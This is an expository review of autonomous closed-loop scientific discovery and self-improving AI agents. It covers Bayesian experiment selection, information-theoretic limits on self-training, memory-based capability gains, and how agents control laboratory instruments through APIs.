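# Autonomous Closed-Loop Discovery as a Route to Self-Improving AI Agents

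## The discovery loop and what it means for an agent to improve

Autonomous closed-loop discovery is research in which a computer program proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, analyses the result, revises its hypotheses and repeats the process. This cycle is called a discovery loop, and it is closed when each result shapes the next cycle without a person carrying it over. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists already use such loops to find better molecules and materials. Some AI researchers also hope that a program that keeps learning from experiments will become a better researcher. Finding a better molecule is poor evidence that the program has become better at research, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling these two kinds of improvement apart.

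### The parts of an agent

Most of these programs are built around a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage. This ability lets it answer questions, write code or draft an experimental plan. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, of which there are usually many billions. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so after a week of work on a problem, the model is the same as before once its working notes are gone.

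The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, the memory it can search and the control code that runs it repeatedly. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that repeatedly perceives, learns, reasons and acts toward a goal. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), where LLM stands for large language model.

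For laboratory work, the harness also needs an instrument API, a software interface through which a program commands a device and reads its state and measurements. For example, a plate reader measures how much light passes through each of 96 small wells. A technician operates it by pressing buttons and copying down numbers, while an agent sends a command through the API (hold at 58 °C for ten minutes, then read every well) and gets back a table. A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out.

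### One cycle, with an enzyme

Suppose an agent is studying an amylase, an enzyme that cuts starch into sugars. The enzyme works faster as the temperature rises to 52 °C, but by 58 °C it has almost stopped working. The agent's task is to find out why.

The agent starts with two explanations. Heat may unfold the protein permanently, as it does the proteins in egg white. Or heat may shake loose something the enzyme needs, in which case the enzyme should recover on cooling. From its general knowledge of enzymes, the agent gives permanent unfolding a 70 per cent chance and reversible loss 30 per cent. It then looks for a test for which the two explanations predict different results. One such test is to heat the enzyme to 58 °C, cool it to 37 °C and measure its activity again, because most of the activity should return if the loss is reversible, but little should if the unfolding is permanent.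 Measuring activity at 59, 60 and 61 °C would be easy but useless, since both explanations predict almost none.

The agent writes the protocol as API commands. A pipetting robot fills the wells, a heating block warms and cools them, and the plate reader tracks a test chemical that turns yellow as the enzyme cuts it. From the rate of yellowing the agent calculates the activity, and it compares the heated wells with control wells that stayed cool. Activity has returned to 85 per cent of the unheated level. Suppose the agent had put the chance of such a recovery at 5 per cent under permanent unfolding and 90 per cent under reversible loss. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives reversible loss a probability of

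(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

This change of confidence is called belief revision, and the next cycle starts from the revised belief. Many amylases hold a calcium ion that stabilizes their shape. The agent now suspects that its enzyme loses calcium at 58 °C, and it plans to repeat the heating with extra calcium in the wells.

A simpler program could also close a loop here by adjusting temperature, acidity and salt to raise activity, without any hypothesis about calcium. According to *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), today's closed-loop laboratories largely work this way. When an experiment fails or gives an odd result, the software adjusts parameters but does not revise the hypothesis. The paper sets a stricter criterion for what it calls long-horizon autonomous discovery. A system must sustain several complete cycles, from hypothesis through design,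 physical execution and interpretation to revision, over a long period and with minimal human intervention. The work must also stay reproducible, safe and traceable to its sources. One successful afternoon with the amylase would not be enough, because the agent would have to keep going when the heating block drifts by a degree, or when a bad batch of the test chemical gives readings that fit neither explanation.

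Zhuang and colleagues give no figures for how many cycles are enough or how little help counts as minimal, so readers could disagree about whether a borderline system qualifies. The criterion also covers only the process, so an agent could meet it for a year without getting better at research.

### From DENDRAL to self-improving agents

Programs that form scientific hypotheses are nearly as old as AI. By 1965, a Stanford group around Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg was working on DENDRAL, which proposed structures for unknown organic molecules. Chemists measured each molecule's mass spectrum, the pattern of fragments it leaves when an instrument breaks it up, and DENDRAL inferred possible structures from that pattern. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, later derived new fragmentation rules by comparing known molecules with their spectra, so some of the system's expertise came from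 data rather than interviews with chemists. In the 2000s and 2010s, robot scientists such as Adam and Eve also carried out the physical experiments.

The newer proposal is that making discoveries could improve the agent that makes them. In *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) devote a chapter to this idea and ask whether agents can drive a self-sustaining cycle of innovation that advances both the agents and humanity. They treat scientific discovery as a form of self-evolution, in which an agent uses instruments through APIs, adds its findings to its knowledge base, and then makes better decisions. They also propose a mathematical measure of an agent's intelligence based on how closely its predictions match the world. By that measure, the agent in the amylase example has become more intelligent because it now predicts the enzyme's behavior better,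 but this does not yet show how well it would do on a different problem.

### A better result, a knowledge gain and a capability gain

Suppose a detergent maker wants the amylase to work at 60 °C. The agent tests 96 combinations of salts and acidity, one per well, and the enzyme in well 41 keeps half its activity at that temperature. This gives the customer what it wanted and improves the agent's task result, but the agent need not know why the mixture works. With 96 tries, one was likely to beat the old recipe by luck. The agent would predict the results of untried mixtures no better than before, and it would start over with another 96 wells for a different enzyme.

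An agent makes a knowledge gain when it gets better at predicting the results of new experiments in the domain it studied. For example, the agent has made one if it follows up the calcium explanation and can then predict how far an untested dose of calcium will raise the temperature limit. To test this, the agent records its predictions in a file before the robot fills the wells.

An agent has gained capability when it performs better on new tasks than it would have without its earlier experience. Suppose its next task involves a lipase, an enzyme that cuts fats, which stops working in acid. What the agent knows about the amylase's calcium may not help, but it may also have learned to test early whether the loss is reversible, because one plate can rule out half the explanations. If it now solves lipase problems with fewer plates than a copy of itself that lacks this lesson, its capability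 has grown. A failed campaign can also increase capability. An agent that never explains the amylase problem has no answer for the customer, but if it notices that wells at the plate's edge lose water at 58 °C and give false readings, it may run every later heating experiment better.

*DiscoveryRSI* (2026), a paper on research agents that learn across investigations, makes a related distinction between two kinds of experience that research generates, one about the hypotheses and the other about the decisions that guide their development. Experience about decisions is more likely to make an agent more capable, because it can apply where the old hypotheses do not.

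Writers on agents do not always distinguish between these things. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "self-evolving layer" of scientific agents, made up of memory, feedback and reflection, and credits this one layer with refining hypotheses, adapting protocols and learning from outcomes. Feng and colleagues, however, in a review of agent systems for scientific discovery and laboratory automation, warn that refining hypotheses does not by itself make a lasting change to a system's organisation. They find such lasting change still limited across all the applications they cover. In the amylase example, the agent's confidence in permanent unfolding fell from 70 to 11 per cent, but its model, tools and instructions did not change.

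### Where an improvement can be kept

An agent that cannot record and reuse experience stays the same after every episode (*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, 2026). An agent can store what it has learned in its knowledge base, world model, tools and instructions, or weights, which differ considerably in what it takes to change them.

The knowledge base is the lasting record of findings, evidence and failures outside the weights. The agent can update it with a single write, such as saving the 85 per cent recovery with its date and raw readings, and a person can later inspect, correct or delete the entry. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) identifies this ease of revision as the main advantage of external memory, but also describes how such memory decays in practice. An old record can rank so low in search results that the agent no longer finds it, and stale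 or conflicting entries accumulate as the store grows. To be useful, a record must survive in storage, the agent must retrieve it and use it in its reasoning, and the task must go better as a result, but many demonstrations of agent memory go no further than retrieval.

The world model is whatever the agent uses to predict the outcome of an action or experiment. For the amylase, it might be a statistical curve that links temperature and calcium to activity, which the agent can refit in seconds after each plate. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) regards self-driving laboratories as a mature template for this kind of learning, since each round of experiments updates an internal model that guides the next round. A better curve adds knowledge about one enzyme, but it may not improve the part of the agent that decides what to investigate. Sometimes the language model itself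 makes the predictions, and improving the world model then requires either more training or better information in the text the language model reads.

Changing an agent's tools or instructions means editing code or text. The agent might write a script that flags suspicious edge wells, or add "test reversibility early" to its instructions. Such edits are quick to make, but finding out whether they help is slow, because an instruction that suits enzymes may waste plates on other problems, and a bug in the script would spoil every later analysis. Liu and colleagues point out that better protocols and tools speed discovery by making the agent's tests faster and more effective, though they do not in themselves make its predictions more accurate.

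Weights change only through further training, which requires examples, some signal of which examples were good, computing power, and access to the weights. Companies with closed models seldom give outsiders that access. Once trained, the agent can use a lesson without looking it up, and the lesson may also apply to cases unlike the one it came from. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists serious drawbacks: a single experience is hard to find, date or delete in the weights, a mistaken lesson can become lasting behaviour, and repeated training can erase older abilities, known as catastrophic forgetting.

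Definitions of a self-evolving agent mostly concern whether some part of the agent has changed. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an agent as a model and a harness, and holds that the agent evolves exactly when either changes. Since the harness includes memory, an agent that saves one false note about calcium has evolved by this definition. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) require that the change come from the agent's own experience, persistently affect how it acts, and aim at better future performance. The system must also be able to explore or start learning on its own initiative. However, an agent may save a false note about calcium in order to improve, and the note may persist without improving its performance.

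### The comparison that would show a capability gain

What settles the matter is a comparison between the same agent with and without its earlier experience, on new tasks, with equal budgets. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes the quantity of interest as

ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t),

where P is performance on a matched task at time t, the stateful agent keeps what it has accumulated, and the reset agent has lost it. For the enzyme agent, one could take twenty enzymes that it has never seen and give both copies the same language model, the same instruments, forty plates per enzyme and the same allowance of computing time. One copy keeps everything it saved from the amylase campaign and the other starts clean. If the experienced copy correctly explains fourteen failures and the clean copy nine, the difference of five is evidence of a capability gain, provided that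 it holds up on repetition.

What "clean" means depends on where the agent kept its lessons. The experimenter can empty a knowledge base or block the agent from reading it, but if the lessons are in the weights, the experimenter has to restore a copy of the model from before it was trained on them. The novelty of the tasks matters just as much. Repeating the amylase experiment tests little beyond recall, using a different amylase tests transfer within an enzyme family, and using the lipase tests whether anything general has carried over.

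Other explanations can survive even a well-matched pair. The experienced copy may do better only because it has more text to read, so a further control gives an agent the full raw history without any organised memory. Another supplies a fixed reference library, to see whether the agent's own accumulated experience adds anything to what it could have looked up. Then there is the price of the experience. Equal budgets on the new tasks leave out the plates already spent on the amylase, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* spreads such costs over later uses:

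average cost per use = (cost of building the memory + cost of maintaining it) / N + cost of each query,

where N is the number of times the agent reuses what it stored. Three days of laboratory time may be a poor investment for one further enzyme and a good one for fifty.

Some experiments already meet part of this standard. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *EdgeBench* that a rising best score proves little, because more attempts mean more chances of a lucky one. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with everything erased in between. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point gap is good evidence that the agent used its experience within a single task, but the experiment did not test for a capability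 gain on new tasks.

*COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests a memory method for language agents on new tasks. One agent averaged 39.0 across four domains without added memory and 57.5 with corrections drawn from earlier tasks. Across four pairings of agent and model, the gains ranged from 8.2 to 20.4 percentage points. Extra computing does not explain these gains, because agents that made several attempts and kept the best used roughly two to three times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and still scored lower on average.

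Experience can also make an agent worse. When *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* applied its comparison to Mem0, a widely used memory system, the agent with memory scored 7.1 points higher than its reset copy after 64 training dialogues but 13.9 points lower after 256. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built a set of expert-checked tasks around a similar measure of gain, which separates what a system learns during the tasks from what its model could already do. Their agents often overfitted to what they had just observed or failed to reuse knowledge from one instance to the next, and the dedicated memory systems did worse than agents that just kept their history in context.

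## Theory: what an experiment can teach an agent

### Intelligence as accurate prediction

The measure of intelligence that Liu and colleagues propose compares two probability distributions over the results of experiments: how likely each result really is, and how likely the agent thinks it is beforehand. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions agree and grows as the agent gives lower probabilities to results that do occur. Let x be a possible set of results, P_W(x) its probability in the world and P_θ(x) the agent's prediction, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the agent's world model (in a language model, the weights). Then

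D₀(θ) = Σ P_W(x) log [P_W(x) / P_θ(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible x. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence comes out in bits.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether anyone can synthesize the iron phosphate CaFe₂(PO₄)₂O. The compound occurs in nature as a mineral, so they set the true probability at 1. An agent that guesses 50 per cent has a divergence of 1 bit. Another agent first calculates the compound's stability from basic physics and finds it likely to form. If this raises its estimate to, say, 80 per cent, its divergence is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits.

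An agent also remembers earlier results, and these should inform its predictions. The full definition therefore makes both distributions depend on the contents of the agent's memory at time t, written M_t, and covers only U, the results that the agent does not yet know. A minus sign makes better prediction a higher score:

IQ_t = − Σ P_W(x | M_t) log [P_W(x | M_t) / P_θ(x | M_t)], summed over x in U.

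The best possible score is zero. The score can't be calculated for an open scientific question because nobody knows P_W, but an experimenter can still compare two agents. Both agents predict the results of the same new experiments, and the experimenter averages −log P_θ over the actual results for each agent. In expectation, this average equals the agent's divergence plus the inherent randomness of the results. The randomness is the same for both agents, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one agent's average from the other's.

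Liu and colleagues also argue that an agent's intelligence, so defined, never falls on average as the agent acquires knowledge. If the agent measures some part Δ of the unknown, they show that

expected IQ_(t+1) = IQ_t + Σ P_W(x | M_t) log [P_W(x | M_t) / P_θ(x | M_t)], summed over x in Δ.

The added term is a divergence, so it cannot be negative. The algebra is correct, but it works because the measurement reveals Δ, which removes the agent's errors about Δ from the score. Suppose an agent gives each of ten untested wells a 50 per cent chance of showing activity, when the true chance is 80 per cent. Its divergence is 0.278 bits per well, or 2.78 bits in total. Once it has measured one well, the total for the remaining nine is 2.50 bits, even if the agent has learned nothing and still predicts 50 per cent for each of them. To detect learning, an experimenter has to score the agent on the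 same set of predictions before and after the measurement.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the same equation that intelligence grows faster when results are more unexpected, which makes a scientific agent a kind of curiosity-driven agent. But the added term depends on the error in the agent's probabilities, and a result can be unexpected without any such error. For example, an agent that already assigns heads a probability of 50 per cent cannot predict the toss of a fair coin, but it has nothing to learn from the result.

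### Choosing an experiment by expected information gain

An agent that is planning its next experiment does not know P_W, so it has to judge the options by its own beliefs. Let p(h) be its confidence in hypothesis h, and p(y | h, e) the probability of result y from experiment e if h is true. Before the experiment, the agent expects y with probability

p(y | e) = Σ p(h) p(y | h, e), summed over the hypotheses.

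Once it has seen y, Bayes' rule gives its new confidence:

p(h | y, e) = p(h) p(y | h, e) / p(y | e).

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h). Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The information gain from a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Since the agent does not yet know which result it will get, it averages over all of them:

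EIG(e) = H[p(h)] − Σ p(y | e) H[p(h | y, e)], summed over the results.

Substituting Bayes' rule for p(h | y, e) and collecting terms gives an equivalent form:

EIG(e) = Σ p(h) Σ p(y | h, e) log₂ [p(y | h, e) / p(y | e)].

The inner sum is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between what one hypothesis predicts and what the agent expects overall. If every hypothesis predicts the same result, the expected gain is zero, which is why measuring the amylase at 59, 60 and 61 °C was useless. Heating the enzyme and cooling it again had an expected gain of 0.55 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty the agent started with.

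A simpler case shows how cost affects the choice of experiment. An agent assigns hypotheses A and B a probability of 50 per cent each and can run either of two tests. The first test costs ten times as much as the second.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive if A is true | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a positive if B is true | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Belief in A after a positive | 90% | 60% |
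| Belief in A after a negative | 10% | 40% |
| Entropy left after either result | 0.469 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.531 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Cost | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Expected gain per unit of cost | 0.053 bits | 0.029 bits |

Test 1 is better value, even though it costs as much as ten runs of test 2. Those ten runs would give the agent only about 0.25 bits in total. This is less than ten times 0.029 bits because the later runs partly repeat what the earlier ones showed.

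The expected gain is an average, and a single result can mislead. If A is true, test 1 comes out positive nine times in ten and raises the agent's belief in A to 90 per cent. Otherwise it comes out negative and lowers the belief to 10 per cent. The average belief in A after the test is 82 per cent, so the test helps, but an agent that stops after one negative result will be confidently wrong. These calculations assume an ideal reasoner, and language-model agents may choose experiments and revise their beliefs differently.

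### When more data makes predictions worse

More experiments give an agent more knowledge, on average, if one of its hypotheses is true and it has the right probability for each result under each hypothesis. If hypothesis A is true, for example, the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to A rises on average with every test, by the divergence between A's predictions and the agent's own.

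Suppose that neither hypothesis is right, and test 1 comes out positive 60 per cent of the time. The agent runs it ten times and gets the expected six positives and four negatives. Each positive multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each negative divides them by 9. The odds are therefore 9⁶/9⁴, or 81 to 1 for A, even though A predicts 90 per cent positives and the real rate is 60 per cent.

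The ten tests raised the agent's predicted probability of a positive result from 50 to 89 per cent, and increased its divergence from the real rate fourteenfold, from 0.029 to 0.405 bits per test. Yet the entropy of its beliefs fell from 1 bit to about 0.1, so by its own calculation it gained 0.9 bits of information. Further testing makes it more certain of the wrong answer. After sixty positives and forty negatives, the odds for A are 9²⁰ to 1, or about twelve billion billion to one.

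The equation of Liu and colleagues still holds here. The agent's expected score rises with each test because finished tests drop out of the sum, even while its prediction for the next test gets worse. Liu and colleagues allow that a given family of world models may never reach zero divergence, and they call the remaining gap a discovery bound. But the agent in this example had an accurate prediction available, since a belief of 62.5 per cent in A would have predicted exactly 60 per cent positives. Bayes' rule moved the agent past that belief because updating by the rule concentrates belief on a single hypothesis, on the assumption that the true one is on the list.

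Choosing its own experiments can add to an agent's trouble, because an agent with a wrong model collects data where that model predicts they will be informative. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that misspecification, meaning that the model does not contain the truth, predicted the presence of this bias, and that models that allowed for more random variation in the results suffered less from it. The ten tests show why, because if the agent had put the chance of a positive at 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, the same six positives and four negatives would have given odds of only 5.4 to 1 and a 64 per cent chance of a positive on the next test.

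*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) builds such caution into the choice of experiment by replacing the usual expected gain with a worst-case version. The agent then prefers experiments that stay informative when its model is somewhat wrong. This makes it less easily misled, but an agent that chooses cautiously between A and B still doesn't consider the hypothesis that the rate is 60 per cent.

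### PiEvo: adding the missing hypothesis

*Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026) describes PiEvo, a system that uses surprising results to extend its list of explanations. The paper distinguishes principles from hypotheses. A principle is a general statement about a mechanism, such as "a tight, short-pitched helix responds most strongly to circularly polarized light." A hypothesis is a specific candidate that an experiment can test, such as a helix with a radius of 60 nanometres and six turns.

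In each round, a language model proposes hypotheses in line with the principle that PiEvo currently trusts most. For every principle on its list, PiEvo also keeps a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction together with an error bar. It then tests the hypothesis with the smallest value of

(expected shortfall)² / information gain,

where the shortfall is how far the result will probably fall below the best one available, and the information gain concerns which principle is right. PiEvo will therefore try a candidate that looks poor, but only if the result should teach it enough about the principles.

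After the experiment, PiEvo compares the result y with the value μ that its favorite principle predicted, and calculates an anomaly score:

S = 1 − exp(−|y − μ| / σ),

where σ combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the measurement. A result one σ away from the prediction scores 0.63, and a result three σ away scores 0.95. Results above a set threshold go into a collection of anomalies, and the language model has to propose a new principle that would explain them. PiEvo then recalculates its confidence in every principle, old and new, from the original priors and the whole history of experiments. A new principle has to account for the old results as well as the odd ones.

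The same procedure would correct the agent that favored A by 81 to 1, which it did only because B fit the result even worse. Hypothesis A predicted nine positives in ten, and the observed six is 3.2 standard deviations below that, for an anomaly score of about 0.96. Suppose the agent now adds hypothesis C, a positive rate of 60 per cent, and gives all three hypotheses equal priors. The chance of exactly six positives is 25 per cent under C, 1.1 per cent under A and 0.01 per cent under B, so the probability of C becomes 96 per cent.

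Pu and colleagues tested PiEvo on four design problems, involving helical nanostructures, bioactive molecules, superconductors and metal complexes. Simulators replaced laboratory experiments, and each system had 24 trials per run. With the language model Qwen3-32B, PiEvo's best designs averaged 90.8 per cent of a reference value. PiFlow, the same group's earlier system with fixed principles, averaged 70.0. Almost two thirds of the difference comes from the molecules, where PiEvo scored 149 and PiFlow 96. On superconductors, PiEvo scored only 37, compared with PiFlow's 34. The researchers also tested PiEvo on the nanostructures with parts of the system switched off. The full version scored 96.4, compared with 85.9 when it could not add principles and 84.0 when it did not use information gain to choose its tests.

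These scores measure only the best design found, so they don't show whether PiEvo could predict new experiments better. A separate case study comes closer to showing a gain in knowledge. Within 30 rounds, PiEvo attributed the optical behavior of a single helix to interference between two kinds of electromagnetic moment, and the researchers then confirmed this with a detailed simulation of the light waves.

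PiEvo depends heavily on the language model's ideas. Pu and colleagues prove that its total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. They assume that PiEvo searches for a new principle at least once every S rounds, and that each search finds an adequate one with probability at least ρ. The average wait for an adequate principle is then at most S/ρ rounds. If PiEvo searched every five rounds with a one-in-ten chance of success, the wait could average fifty rounds, twice the budget in the experiments. If the language model never proposes an adequate principle, ρ is zero and the proof gives no guarantee.

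The likelihoods are another weak point. PiEvo's Gaussian processes predict a result from how similar the hypothesis and the principle are as text, which may have little to do with the physics. Pu and colleagues counted a principle as valid if predictions based on it reached an R² above 0.1, a low bar that means explaining about a tenth of the variation in the results. Only 43 per cent of the principles passed on the nanostructure task, compared with 80 to 95 per cent on the other three tasks. They regard a low R² as useful because it marks a principle as wrong.

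### What an agent can learn without a new experiment

A language model can write thousands of pages in the time a laboratory takes to heat one plate, so an agent can study its own output much faster than it can run experiments. But the data processing inequality limits how much it can improve this way. By this theorem, processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source.

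Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to models that train on their own text. Let X be the facts of interest, Z_t the model after t rounds of training, and I(X; Z_t) the mutual information between them, the number of bits that the model contains about the facts. The model generates text, and the next model learns from that text alone. Everything the new model knows about X has then passed through the old one, so

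I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

If the model does not know whether the amylase holds calcium, a thousand pages of its own writing about amylases will not settle the matter. An outside signal S, such as a measurement, raises the limit:

I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t),

where the last term is the information in S that the model did not already have. Li and colleagues call a training process information-closed if it lacks such a signal and information-open if it has one. By their definition a closed discovery loop is information-open, because instrument readings enter it in every cycle.

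They give an example from their own work of what can happen without a signal. A model had to infer a user's requirements and judge whether answers met them, and in each round it trained on its own earlier judgments. Although the answers stayed the same, the model accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected almost all of them. Its criticism looked plausible in every round.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a similar process over 15 rounds with a small language model and a set of mathematics problems. One copy of the model wrote questions, and another answered each question several times and then trained on its own most common answer. Accuracy on separate test problems rose until round 4, levelled off and began to decline at round 9. To predict this, the researchers fitted a small model to the text of each round and measured how much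 worse it predicted the text of the next. This measure of novelty reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. However, it measures only whether the text is new, so a round of gibberish would also score high.

Accuracy still rose for four rounds when the model was trained on its own majority vote. The inequality does not rule this out, since it limits how much information a model contains, and a model may contain information that it cannot yet use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) base their reply on this distinction in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, pointing out that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone. AlphaZero began with little more than those rules and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In the classical sense it gained almost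 no information, although training filled megabytes of weights with knowledge of openings and tactics.

Mathematics works the same way. Liu and colleagues note that the theorems of Euclidean geometry all follow from five axioms, but a person can know the axioms without knowing the theorems. They cite AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests extra points to add to a diagram and a logic program derives everything that follows. It solved 25 of 30 recent olympiad-level geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reconciles such results with the inequality on the grounds that computation leaves the amount of information about an outside mechanism fixed but makes more of it accessible to a reasoner with limited time and memory.

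A model can learn much more from some computations than from others. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Given a row of 64 cells, the models had to predict its state after 48 steps. They mastered one rule almost at once, made no progress on another, whose output looked random to them, and kept improving on a third throughout training. The programs for the three rules are nearly the same and take the same computing power to run. Finzi and colleagues call the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data its epiplexity, which was highest for the third rule. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the idea to models that set their own exercises, which should be neither too simple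 nor too hard for the model's current stage.

The two accounts treat proof checkers differently. Li and colleagues count them among the outside signals that add information. But a checker is a fixed program whose verdicts follow from the axioms, so a learner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from it. A real model benefits because the checker reliably does work the model often gets wrong. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend proof systems such as Lean as a source of training examples. Lean can supply any number of theorems with correct proofs, whereas a model that trains on unchecked text from another model often gets worse or soon stops improving.

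How much extra computation helps a laboratory agent depends on whether its existing knowledge already determines the answer. The agent can calculate a compound's stability from known physics, as in the iron phosphate example, or reanalyze data from old plates and find that the edge wells always read low. But it has to run an experiment to learn whether this amylase holds calcium if neither its records nor any theory it can calculate with determines the answer.

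### Why better prediction may not mean greater capability

An agent that predicts the amylase perfectly may still be no better at explaining the lipase. Even within a single task, a smaller divergence may not help, because the measure weights every bit equally, regardless of its use to the agent. Suppose the detergent maker's agent has 1,000 possible mixtures, exactly one of which keeps the amylase working at 60 °C. Half of the mixtures also turn cloudy, which does not matter. If the agent starts out knowing only the average rates, its divergence is about 11 bits for which mixture works and 1,000 bits for which ones turn cloudy. Learning to predict cloudiness perfectly would reduce the divergence by 1,000 bits without bringing the agent any closer to the mixture the customer wants, while learning which mixture works would reduce it by only about 11 bits.

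Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a rival measure, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Accurate predictions help with this, but the agent must also work out how to use them. An agent that knows the rules of chess can predict the board after any legal move with certainty, so its divergence is zero, but it may still lose every game. AlphaZero needed thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips to get from the rules to strong play.

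A model that predicts its data less well can even perform better on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position before the moves. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. Given enough computing power, models trained on it predicted the same games less well but learned more structure. Finzi and colleagues report that reordering data this way can improve performance on tasks outside the training data, though they add that more structure does not guarantee an improvement on any particular task.

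## Engineering reports: how agents perceive and act through instrument APIs

An agent can learn from an experiment only if its command reaches the instrument and the right data come back. If a sample never reached the detector, for example, the agent will learn something false from the result. Engineering reports describe how research groups build this connection, usually by following one system through one or two experimental campaigns. They can show that a discovery loop runs, where it breaks and how much human help it needs. They are poorly suited to showing that the agent improves, because that requires comparing it on new tasks with a copy that lacks the experience.

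### One command, from the agent to the instrument and back

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, document the whole path for an agent at the University of Toronto. (This is a different group from Liu, Li and colleagues, discussed in the previous section.) The agent operates a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument. The chromatograph pushes a sample through a packed column, which different compounds leave at different times, and the mass spectrometer then ionizes them and sorts the ions by mass. The chemists wanted to find the best way to oxidize p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound, into a dye. Their 28-well plate held six oxidants at four doses each, plus four controls.

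To measure well E2, for example, which contains a low dose of potassium permanganate, the agent issues a typed action, a command whose fields, such as the well, measurement method and injection volume, accept only certain kinds of value. Software in the agent's own process then checks that the values are valid, that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, and that a researcher has switched on agent execution for the project and approved the campaign's limits. These limits fix the objective, metric, method, injection volume, number of injections and the wells the agent may use.

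Next, the laboratory's database service confirms that E2 is a registered sample in this project and opens a measurement record. A third program, on the computer that controls the instrument, reserves the instrument so that two sessions can't use it at once. It also checks that the method is on an approved list and that the queue has room. If any check fails, the agent gets an error message that explains why.

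The instrument draws 0.2 microlitres from the well and runs a seven-minute separation. It records how much light the emerging liquid absorbs at several wavelengths, along with a long series of mass spectra. A background program detects the finished file, copies it to the project and starts a new turn for the agent. The agent calls conventional analysis software to find the peaks and measure their areas.

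Before interpreting a product peak, the agent has to check whether the measurement worked. The chemists had added the same amount of a reference compound, acetanilide, to every well. If the acetanilide peak is missing, the sample probably never arrived, so a missing dye peak isn't evidence that the reaction failed. The agent flagged two wells, B2 and C4, as failed transfers. In E2 the reference peak was present, so the agent could look for the dye's ion at a mass-to-charge ratio of 211 and divide the dye's absorbance by that of the acetanilide. The result for E2 was 77.6 per cent of that for the best well on the plate.

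The agent then saves the result with its notes and any warnings, next to the raw file and a log of every command. It rereads these records at the start of each turn, so the loop can continue after the software restarts.

*PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes a similar design for secondary ion mass spectrometry, which fires ions at a surface and analyzes the material this knocks loose. The agent judges each measurement from a reduced version of the data. It acts by writing requests to a channel, and a separate control program carries them out. This makes a run easy to audit, but the agent perceives only what the reduced data keeps. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a scientist at an instrument may notice an unexpected clue and change course immediately. An agent that receives a table of peak areas won't notice that a well has turned cloudy unless someone has added a camera.

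The case for using an agent for these steps is that nobody can list in advance everything that will go wrong during a run. An ordinary program could carry out most of the steps, and *PACE-SIMS* comes with one that reproduces its agent's run from the saved data, but its developers wrote that program after they knew what had happened.

### Why instruments are harder to connect than software

An agent that writes code can already use thousands of computational tools, which accept text, run in many copies at once and usually allow a fresh start after a mistake. Laboratory devices offer few of these conveniences. According to Anthropic, most devices do not communicate with each other, and a laboratory typically needs weeks or months to integrate its hardware. One microscopy rig at the Janelia Research Campus used seven vendor programs with no shared interface. Operators must get much of what they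 need to know from paper manuals or colleagues, and some devices have no programming interface. For *PACE-SIMS*, building the instrument interface was most of the work.

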